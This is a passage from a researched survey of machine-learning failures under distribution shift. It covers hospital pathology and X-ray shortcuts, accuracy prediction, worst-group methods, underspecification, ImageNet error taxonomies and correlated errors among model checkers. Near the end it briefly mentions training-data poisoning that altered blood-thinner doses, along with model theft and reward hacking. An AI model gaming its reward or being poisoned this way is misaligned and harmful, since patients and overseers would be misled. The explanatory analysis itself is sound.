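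Accuracy at the training hospitals is a poor predictor of accuracy at the fifth hospital, the new one. When Koh and colleagues chose model versions by their accuracy at the training hospitals instead of at the fourth hospital, accuracy at the training hospitals rose from 93.2% to 98.7%, but accuracy at the new hospital fell from 70.3% to 65.8%. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the new one. The scores near 95% suggest that the new slides are not simply too hard.

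Networks of the same design, trained on the same data, can differ widely in their accuracy on data from a new source. Koh and colleagues trained one design ten times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples, and accuracy at the new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) reports even more variation from retraining only the final classifier of one trained network. Evidently, many solutions fit the data from the training hospitals, and some of them rely on cues that are not reliable elsewhere.

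Methods designed for such shifts did not help. Three of them averaged 59.5%, 64.2% and 68.4% accuracy at the new hospital, all below the 70.3% from standard training. Miller and colleagues found that strong data augmentation made the results less variable but did not remove the problem. More recently, *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reported the same pattern, with 96.6% accuracy at the training hospitals and 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two. That experiment used the same older network design, so it does not show how current pathology models would do.

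A hospital can learn much more by labeling a small amount of its own data. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, accuracy on 1% of the new hospital's patches, fewer than 1,000, had a correlation of 99.87% with accuracy on the full set. The correlation may be a little lower in practice, since the small sample probably came from the same few slides as the rest, and patches from next year's patients could differ more.

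### Predicting accuracy without labels

Labelling even a few hundred tissue patches takes an expert's time, so researchers have looked for ways to predict accuracy from unlabelled data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when networks' accuracies on old and new data fall along a line, the rates at which pairs of networks give the same answer often fall along nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can find the line from agreement on old and new data, then use it to predict a network's accuracy on the new source from its accuracy on the old one.

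Another method sets a threshold on the network's confidence. If the network is right on 90% of ordinary test images, the developer finds the confidence level that it exceeds on 90% of those images. If it exceeds that level on only 70% of the new images, the method predicts 70% accuracy. A third method, called confidence optimal transport, compares the mix of labels that the network predicts on the new data with the mix of true labels in the old data.

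In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. They checked whether each method ranked the models correctly. In the table, 1 means the ranking was perfect, 0 means it was unrelated to the correct ranking, and −1 means it was exactly reversed.

| Test data | Agreement | Confidence threshold | Optimal transport | Average of ten methods |
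|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.991 | 0.951 | 0.980 | 0.746 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.357 | 0.565 |
| ObjectNet | 0.973 | 0.794 | 0.706 | 0.620 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | −0.637 | 0.296 | 0.796 | 0.185 |
| Waterbirds, misleading backgrounds | 0.473 | 0.219 | −0.960 | 0.059 |
| Chest X-rays, worst patient group | −0.530 | 0.052 | −0.786 | −0.248 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods do well on artificial corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. This is a little too harsh on the best methods, since agreement ranked models almost perfectly on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. One method that ranked models in roughly the reverse order on most datasets also lowers the averages.

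The failures on medical images matter more. The agreement method works only when networks' accuracies follow the line, and at the new Camelyon17 hospital they don't reliably do so. A hospital that used agreement to choose between networks would tend to pick the worse ones. Liang and colleagues also found that methods based on agreement systematically overestimate accuracy when training data contain misleading cues. Optimal transport worked well on Camelyon17, but on Waterbirds it ranked models almost exactly in reverse order of accuracy. A developer would need some labelled data from a new site to know which method to trust there, and could use those labels to measure accuracy directly.

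## Why do networks rely on cues that later mislead them?

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. For example, a network may do well at the hospitals in its training data but badly at a new one because it relies on a cue that doesn't work there. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures of deep networks share one underlying cause, reliance on shortcuts.

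"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives the example of a network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: judging by shape, counting white pixels (the moons are smaller) and judging by position. The network learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same cue, so it cannot show which rule a network has learned.

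### Pneumonia and the hospital

The best-known medical case comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. The share of X-rays labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

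They trained networks on data from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and used data from Indiana only for testing. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
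| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. The combined test is easier because it also compares pneumonia X-rays from one hospital with pneumonia-free X-rays from the other. About 91% of the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. Across all pairs of one pneumonia and one pneumonia-free X-ray, a rule that ignored the lungs and scored every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray would order about 73% correctly and tie on another 25%. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

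To check that networks exploit the difference, they built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
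| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on X-rays from the hospitals they were trained on. Networks trained with unequal pneumonia rates across hospitals scored lower on X-rays from Indiana than those trained with equal rates, but that drop is less certain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia X-rays and the error margins overlap.

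A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct on more than 99.9% of X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. It used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but removing the token would not have stopped it from identifying the hospital. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

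In this study, the token showed up in the network trained to name hospitals. The pneumonia networks did learn something about lungs, since they did better than guessing within each hospital, so the study is overstated when people retell it, as they often do, as one in which a pneumonia network relied on the token instead of the lungs. The network trained on both hospitals even had the highest score in Indiana. The clearest danger was the figure of 0.931, which would have led a new hospital to expect too much.

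The risk remains even when a network is trained and tested at a single hospital. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency-department X-rays from its ward X-rays every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers discovered only by looking through the images by hand.

### Why training picks up the cue

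Using a shortcut makes sense for a network if the proper feature is unreliable or much harder to learn. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows that linear classifiers use shortcuts even when the proper feature is reliable and not much harder to learn. The paper identifies two causes, which a small example can illustrate.

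Suppose a classifier must tell cows from camels using two numbers, shape and background. Shape is always positive for cows and negative for camels, so it is enough to identify every animal correctly. Background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The classifier computes w₁ × shape + w₂ × background and answers "cow" if the result is positive. The two classes are symmetric, so we only need to analyze the cows.

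**Geometric skew.** Given enough time, standard training of a linear classifier tends towards the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. This is the same as finding the smallest weights that give every cow a score of at least 1. If every cow has shape 1, the conditions are

w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 for cows on grass, and w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1 for cows on sand.

The smallest weights are (1, 0), which ignore the background no matter how rare cows on sand are.

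Now suppose a few cows are partly hidden and have shape 0.2. Because most cows stand on grass, the training data happen to include hidden cows on grass but none on sand. The strictest conditions become

0.2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 for hidden cows on grass, and w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1 for clear cows on sand.

Using shape alone would take weights of (5, 0), with an L2 norm of 5. The weights (5/3, 2/3) also meet both conditions and have a norm of 1.8, so training converges to them. The resulting classifier gets every training example right, but a hidden cow on sand scores 0.2 × 5/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so it labels the cow a camel.

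The skew arises because a small group contains fewer hard examples than the full dataset, so smaller weights are enough to separate it by shape. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights required for MNIST and CIFAR-10 grow with the number of images. They also proved that the background weight lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1, where r is the norm required for the small group divided by the norm required for all the data. In the example, r is 1/5, so the background weight must lie between 0.11 and 4, and its actual value is 0.67.

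**Statistical skew.** If every cow in the training data has shape 1, as before, and 90% of the cows stand on grass, the ideal weights ignore the background, but training approaches them extremely slowly. When the weights start at zero, the first step changes each one in proportion to its feature's average agreement with the label, which is 1 for shape and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for background.

With an exponential loss, e^(−score) for each cow, the background weight then rises until the pull from cows on grass equals the pull from cows on sand:

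0.9e^(−(w₁ + w₂)) = 0.1e^(−(w₁ − w₂)), which gives w₂ = ½ ln 9 ≈ 1.1.

The shape weight keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps, because the loss and its gradient shrink as the scores improve. With a step size of 1, the shape weight reaches about 4.1 after 100 steps. A hidden cow on sand would then score 0.2 × 4.1 − 1.1 ≈ −0.3, which is wrong again. The background weight is a tenth of the shape weight only after about 100,000 steps, and a twentieth only after about 6 billion.

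To see whether statistical skew also affects deep networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so they cannot create geometric skew. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on the duplicated data were more easily misled when the cue changed. Real tasks are messier, and the researchers expect them to have further causes of failure.

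### Training against small perturbations

In the cow example, the shortcut makes the classifier harder to attack. The nearest training example is 0.2 from the boundary of the shape-only classifier but 0.56 from the boundary of the classifier that also uses the background. An attacker limited to perturbations with an L2 norm of 0.3 could fool the shape-only classifier on a hidden cow on grass, but could not fool the other classifier on any training example. Adversarial training would therefore favour the classifier that uses the background, even though it fails on sand.

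In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that adversarial training with an L2 budget, or with an L1 budget (which limits the sum of the absolute changes), increased reliance on misleading features in a linear regression model with separate core and misleading features. With an L-infinity budget, this happened only when the misleading features had a larger scale than the core ones.

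Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) calculated in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* that L-infinity perturbations can also reduce reliance on a shortcut if the shortcut is only moderately correlated with the label, or if the core feature is easier to separate. When the shortcut was strongly correlated with the label and easier to separate than the core feature, both L2 and L-infinity perturbations could do harm. The experiments used linear classifiers and artificial data with two features.

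There is less evidence from large networks. The adversarially trained CLIP models in Jia and colleagues' audit did worse than standard CLIP on photographs with misleading words. This fits the theory, but the audit was not designed to isolate the cause. Developers who use adversarial training should at least check whether accuracy has fallen on inputs that lack the usual cue.

### Worst-group accuracy

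One way to check whether a network relies on a cue is to group the test data by label and cue, then measure accuracy on each group. *Worst-group accuracy*, the lowest of these accuracies, reveals failures that the average hides.

The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. In the training data, most birds appear on the matching background. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared many ways of improving performance on the group a network classifies worst in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, including their own method, MARLA, which adds a small correction to a trained network in the directions where its errors concentrate.

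| Method | Group labels used | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| Retrain the classifier with balanced classes | None | 89.2% | 76.3% |
| Retrain the last layer on held-out data | None | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| MARLA | None | 93.7% | 90.1% |
| Train again with more weight on errors | None | 88.9% | 71.2% |
| Train again with more weight on errors | For tuning | 93.3% | 86.7% |

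Retraining only the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by about 20 points. The network had evidently already learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

The last two rows show how much a method can depend on group labels. Training again on the first network's errors seems to need no group labels, but it barely beat standard training when its settings were chosen without them. Such methods can even do worse than standard training. On a registry of heart patients, one that reweights the last layer had a worst-group accuracy of 52.7% without group labels, compared with 93.3% for standard training.

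Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, targets the weakest group directly. It chooses the model h that solves

minimise over h: the highest average loss of h on any named group.

On CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, Gourabathina and colleagues gave the method patients' race but not their gender, then tested it on every combination of the two. Worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 69.6%, while average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 80.9%. Anyone using the method would have to decide whether the large gain for the worst group justifies the extra errors on other patients.

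Group DRO also needs someone to define the groups and label the training examples by group. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that there is always some group whose omission leaves the method with no guaranteed advantage over standard training, or allows it to do worse on that group. A hospital that doesn't know its scanners differ cannot aim for equal accuracy across them unless an automatic search first finds the weak group. MARLA does not need group labels, but it can correct only failures that appear in the data used for the correction, and it cannot supply a feature that the network never learned.

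### Equal test scores, different networks

Sometimes the training data do not determine whether a network will use the shortcut. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of shape (1 for a cow, −1 for a camel) and background (1 for grass, −1 for sand), and every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) then all give every cow a score of 2 and every camel −2, so they perform identically on any test data with the same pattern. For a cow on sand, they give scores of 2, 0 and −2 respectively.

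D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this problem *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Which of these models a developer gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples.

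D'Amour et al. (2020) trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed, then compared how much their scores varied on ordinary images and on unfamiliar ones.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| ImageNet-C, strongest pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ImageNet-C, strongest contrast change | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
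| ImageNet-C, strongest brightness change | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks scored almost the same on ImageNet, but their scores on pixelated images varied more than twenty times as much. A network's ImageNet score barely predicted its rank on the corrupted images. This is consistent with accuracy on the line, which compares networks whose ordinary accuracies differ widely. Thirty copies of a larger model, pretrained on 300 million images, also varied far more on some corruptions than on ImageNet, so more training data did not remove the problem.

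D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in a system that detects eye disease in diabetic patients. Ten versions trained with different seeds varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test set. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly differed on the new one. The evidence from a skin-disease system was weaker. Accuracy on one of four skin types seemed to vary more than chance would explain, but with four comparisons, one such result could easily be a coincidence.

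A shortcut that improves ordinary accuracy needs a different remedy from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues describe skin photographs in which doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious spots. The ink carries information about the doctor's judgement that the skin may not show, so the most accurate model for those photographs has to use it. Retraining with another seed won't help, and developers need different data. But if retrained copies disagree on stress tests, some of them may already be good enough, and developers can identify them with a suitable test. They have to test the exact network to be deployed, because a good result for one copy may not hold for another.

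### Shortcuts in vision-language models

General-purpose models learn from far more varied data than a bird classifier, but they can still follow misleading cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects such cases from GPT-4o's mistakes. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine, and the umbrella may lead a model to answer that it is raining.

The researchers began with 11,225 image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 mistakes that a misleading cue might explain, and people confirmed 194 of them. For each of these, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. The researchers kept a case if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. This left 124 cases, each with the original image and ten generated ones.

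None of the 15 models tested scored above 37.9% on the original images, where guessing would give 40.7%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they scored 64% to 85%. Scores on the original images overstate the weakness, because the researchers chose images that had fooled GPT-4o. On the generated images with the cue, the best model, o4-mini, scored 51.5%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

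A prompt that warned of misleading cues raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9%. Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples) helped two smaller models much more. Yang and colleagues tested these smaller models on kinds of cue that were absent from the fine-tuning data.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, misleading cues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary questions | Llama-3.2-11B, misleading cues | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary questions |
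|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Generated images with misleading cues | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Both kinds | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Accuracy on misleading images roughly doubled, but the models lost 14 and 17 points on ordinary questions. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions lowered accuracy by only one or two points, so further training alone does not explain the loss. Yang and colleagues suggest that some of the models' accuracy on ordinary questions comes from shortcuts. Alternatively, fine-tuning on the new examples may have taught the models to avoid the obvious answer, which was usually wrong in those examples. A developer who reported only the gain on misleading images would hide a loss that is serious because ordinary questions are much more common in use.

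### What makes a correlation "spurious"?

Researchers often call misleading cues "spurious correlations", but they disagree about what the term means. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed the machine-learning literature and found very few papers that used a causal definition. Researchers instead judged a correlation by one of four standards:

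- **Relevance**: does the cue have anything to do with the task?
- **Generalisability**: does it still work on new data?
- **Human-likeness**: would a person use it?
- **Harmfulness**: does using it cause social or ethical harm?

The metal token on a chest X-ray fails all four tests, but other cues fail only some. Bell and Wang point out that moonlight and the tides are correlated only because both depend on the moon, yet the brightness of the night could still help predict the tide. A scan pattern that no doctor can see fails the test of human-likeness, but using it might save lives. Geirhos and colleagues note that in medicine we may want a system to do better than people rather than copy them.

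Generalisability is the easiest of the four to measure, but a network that generalises can still rely on a misleading cue. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A network could learn to detect the tube, and because hospitals everywhere use them, it might score well at every new site. It would still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. To find this fault, a developer would have to test the network on patients without a tube.

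## How can errors be sorted by kind and severity?

The same error can have different causes. When a network misses a collapsed lung, it may have relied on a chest tube as a cue, the lung may have been unusual, or the scan may have been wrongly labelled. Someone has to examine the mistakes to tell these cases apart. An *error taxonomy* is a scheme for sorting mistakes by kind, cause or severity.

### Reviewing every mistake by hand

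The most thorough example is *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), which studied the mistakes that ViT-3B, a network with three billion weights, made on ImageNet. ViT-3B scored 89.5% on the original labels, which allow one class per image. But about a fifth of the images show objects from several classes, so the team used 20,000 images for which earlier reviewers had accepted more than one label where needed. On these, ViT-3B scored 96.3% and made 676 apparent mistakes, all of which the team examined.

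In 221 cases, the network gave an answer that no earlier model had given, so nobody had yet judged it. Five reviewers looked at each case, discussed any disagreements, and then voted. They decided that in 140 cases the network was right or the official label was wrong. One answer was "taxi", for a car whose yellow colour was the only sign that it might be one. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of that city's taxis, and found the same car model and style of licence plate.

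The team then went through the other mistakes, sometimes overruling the earlier reviewers. Of the original 676 mistakes, 298 turned out to be correct, unclear or due to bad labels. This left 378 real mistakes and raised the network's accuracy to 97.9%. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the team did not check images where the network agreed with the official label, so an answer still counted as correct when both were wrong.

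The reviewers sorted the 378 mistakes into four categories.

| Category | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Fine-grained**: the network confuses two similar classes | A wall clock labelled "sundial" | 64.0% |
| **Fine-grained, out of vocabulary**: the image shows something that is not an ImageNet class, and the network names a similar class | A chinchilla labelled "hamster" | 14.3% |
| **Spurious correlation**: the surroundings suggest an object that is not there | A desk with a mouse and monitor labelled "desktop computer" | 13.8% |
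| **Non-prototypical**: the object is an unusual example of its class | An odd-looking stove labelled "hamper" | 7.9% |

They also rated each mistake as *major* if a person who knew the class definitions would find it obviously wrong, or *minor* if it was subtler. Labelling dough a jigsaw puzzle was major, while confusing a kuvasz with a Great Pyrenees, another large white dog, was minor. They judged 40.7% of the mistakes major. Yet on 1,000 images that people had also labelled, the network scored 97.8% and the best person 97.4%. A network can therefore be more accurate than a trained person on average and still make mistakes that hardly any person would make.

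The mistakes were also spread across many pairs of classes. Most confused pairs came up only once or twice, and the most common pairs only five times, so extra training data for a few classes would not have fixed many of the mistakes.

Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 images on which at least three of four strong models made major mistakes, and proposed them as a test that future models should pass almost perfectly. In 2022, the best model that wasn't used to choose the images got 42 right, though newer models may do better.

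### Automating the review

Expert review is too slow to repeat for every new model. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program that assigns errors to the same four categories and ran it on 962 models. For each apparent error, it works through these steps and stops at the first one that fits:

1. **Overlapping classes.** Accept the answer if it means the same as the label or includes it. ImageNet has a class "tusker", meaning any animal with tusks, so "tusker" is a correct answer for an African elephant.
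2. **Missing labels.** Accept the answer if it names something else in the image, such as the barn in a photograph labelled "ox".
3. **Fine-grained errors.** Check whether the answer and a correct label belong to the same group of easily confused classes, such as cornet and French horn. The team defined 161 of these groups by hand.
4. **Out-of-vocabulary errors.** Use CLIP to find the ten most similar training images. If any of them belongs to the same group as the answer, the photograph probably shows something of that sort. CLIP then picks the best name from a longer list. If that name is not an ImageNet class, the error is out of vocabulary.
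5. **Non-prototypical objects.** Look the image up in the list that Vasudevan and colleagues had made.
6. **Spurious correlations.** Check whether the answer and a correct label often appear together in other images, as skis and ski masks do. The program uses 1,019 such pairs.
7. **Model failures.** Count everything left over as an unexplained failure, the most severe kind.

The program therefore gives each error the least severe explanation that fits. For ViT-3B, it left 62 of the 378 mistakes unexplained, or 16.4%.

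Across the 962 models, unexplained failures fell faster than total errors as accuracy rose. For example, if one model makes 100 errors and 40 are unexplained, a better model might make 50 errors with 10 unexplained. For man-made objects, the unexplained share fell about three times as fast once accuracy passed roughly 93%. Models trained on more data also had a smaller share of unexplained failures than equally accurate models trained on less.

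Vasudevan and colleagues, by contrast, found no statistical evidence that stronger models fix major errors first. The two results are compatible. Major errors made up 40.7% of ViT-3B's mistakes and 35.7% of those made by a second, more accurate network. This difference is consistent with the larger study, but with only a few hundred mistakes per network it could easily be chance. The two teams also measured different things, since an error can be obvious to a person and still have an explanation.

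The order of the steps assumes that the mildest explanation that fits an error is the right one. If a network mistakes a cornet for a French horn because the photograph shows a setting where French horns are common, the program will still call the error fine-grained. The order also assumes that some kinds of error are milder than others in every use. Confusing two similar mushrooms is a fine-grained error, but it can kill someone if one of them is poisonous. Severity here measures how understandable a mistake is, which can differ greatly from the harm it would do in a particular system.

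The program can also count correct answers as failures. When the human reviewers checked the second network's new answers, they found that 46.5% were correct or involved a problematic label. No one checks the new answers of the 962 models, so some of their "failures" are probably correct answers missing from the label lists.

### Unusual images and faulty labels

A factor matters only if it is more common among a network's mistakes than among all the images. If 30% of the mistakes show an object in an unusual pose, for example, fewer than 30% of all the images must show one for pose to matter. *ImageNet-X* (2022) makes this comparison possible by labeling such factors in all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Trained annotators compared each image with three typical images of its class and marked which of sixteen factors set it apart, such as pose, style, an object blocking the view, or an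 unusual breed or type. They could mark several factors and add a description in their own words.

If a network gets 10% of all images wrong but 25% of those with a partly hidden object, hidden objects are a weakness worth investigating. The difference doesn't prove that they cause the errors, since such images may also be darker or more cluttered. The meaning of "typical" depends on one network, ResNet-50, because the three comparison images were the ones it classified correctly with the most confidence.

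Label faults distort comparisons between models as well as their scores. Vasudevan and colleagues found that 797 validation images also appear in ImageNet's training set with a different label. Of the training labels they could check, 66% were also acceptable descriptions of the image. A network trained on ImageNet can learn which of several acceptable labels the dataset tends to use, while a general-purpose model has had less opportunity to do so.

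Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* by relabelling 31,250 validation images from 625 classes. Of these images, 37.9% had more than one correct label and 4.3% had none. In another 9.6%, the original label was wrong. The table compares three multimodal models with SigLIP 2, which was trained on images and captions, and EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. The last column covers images with a single correct label that differs from the original.

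| Model | Original labels | New labels | Images with a wrong original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 37.1% | 47.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 76.7% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 82.4% | 38.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | 84.1% | 87.1% | 33.9% |
| EVA-02 | 90.1% | 90.0% | 26.8% |

The new labels cut EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o from 13.7 points to 7.7. Part of the change comes from a scoring rule. Kisel and colleagues counted any answer as correct on the 4.3% of images with no valid label, which could account for up to 4.3 points of each model's gain. The rule does not affect the last column, where GPT-4o was well ahead of EVA-02.

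The new labels are not perfect either. In a second check, annotators looked at disputed images on which GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels. In about half the cases, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to the label. They did not know which answer came from GPT-4o, but seeing the suggestions may still have influenced them.

Some apparent errors had nothing to do with vision. LLaVA-OneVision, another multimodal model, gave an answer outside the list of permitted classes for 26.8% of the images, and all of these count as wrong under strict scoring. When Kisel and colleagues replaced each such answer with the permitted class closest in meaning, the model's score on the original labels rose from 43.4% to 52.7%.

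### Do two models make the same mistakes?

The categories so far describe one model's errors. A developer who uses a second model as a backup also needs to know whether both fail on the same inputs. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) measures this with *error consistency*, which is how often two observers are both right or both wrong on the same input, corrected for chance.

If the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and make their mistakes independently, the share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong should be

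c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If the observed share is c_obs, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means that the observers fail on exactly the same inputs.

Suppose two networks each get 900 of 1,000 images right. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on about 810 images and both wrong on about 10, so c_exp is 0.82. In fact, both are wrong on 60 images. Each then has 40 mistakes of its own, and both are right on 860, so c_obs is 0.92. This gives κ = 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when accuracies are equal, κ can be interpreted as the proportion of images on which one network copies the other, answering independently on the rest. Here, it is as if the second network copied the first on 56%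 of images.

Geirhos and colleagues compared image networks with people on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Error consistency between two people averaged 0.331. It was only 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person, but 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system. On line drawings, two networks with very different designs reached 0.793. Li and colleagues report that newer vision models are closer to people, with values of 0.15 to 0.45 on LAION-C.

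Small differences in κ mean little. Klein and colleagues calculate that with 400 images, the uncertainty around κ spans about 0.2. When they reanalysed well-known comparisons, they still found the gap between people and machines, but many of the differences between models were not statistically significant. κ also depends on accuracy. If one observer makes no mistakes, κ is 0 no matter how the other performs, and two observers with very different accuracies cannot have a high κ.

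Error consistency only takes into account whether each answer is wrong. When models check each other, it also matters whether they give the same wrong answer, because then there is no disagreement to reveal the error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two language models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

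A majority vote among models cannot fix mistakes that most of them share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how much protection a second checker gives. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim at the rate

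p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checkers wrongly accepted 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors were independent, both would accept only 0.5% of false claims. If the weaker checker also made every mistake the better one made, both would accept 5%, and the weaker checker would add no protection.

Developers often hope to avoid shared errors by combining models from different companies, but a more accurate checker can be a better choice than one from a different family. In tests on 15 open-weight models, Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to judge claims from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula helps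 explain these results. With error rates of 10% and 5%, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 2.9% to 2.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering the weaker checker's error rate to 5% reduces them to 2.0%.

Gorbett and colleagues point out that some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. A model that accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72 must be wrong about one of the two claims. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. But this check misses the case where both models accept only the false claim, because neither contradicts itself.

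### General lists of failures

ImageNet's categories apply only to classifiers with a fixed list of labels. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard set out to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers a shared vocabulary for failures across machine learning. They divided failures by whether an attacker causes them.

Their list has eleven intentional failures. Some attacks change the model's input, for example by adding small perturbations. Others target the training data. In one case, researchers added malicious records to a medical dataset and changed the recommended dose of a blood thinner by about 75% for half of the patients. Attackers can also steal a model or recover private information from it. For each attack, the list gives the property at risk: confidentiality, integrity or availability.

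The six unintentional failures are reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the designer did not want), harmful side effects, distribution shift, natural adversarial examples, common corruptions and incomplete testing.

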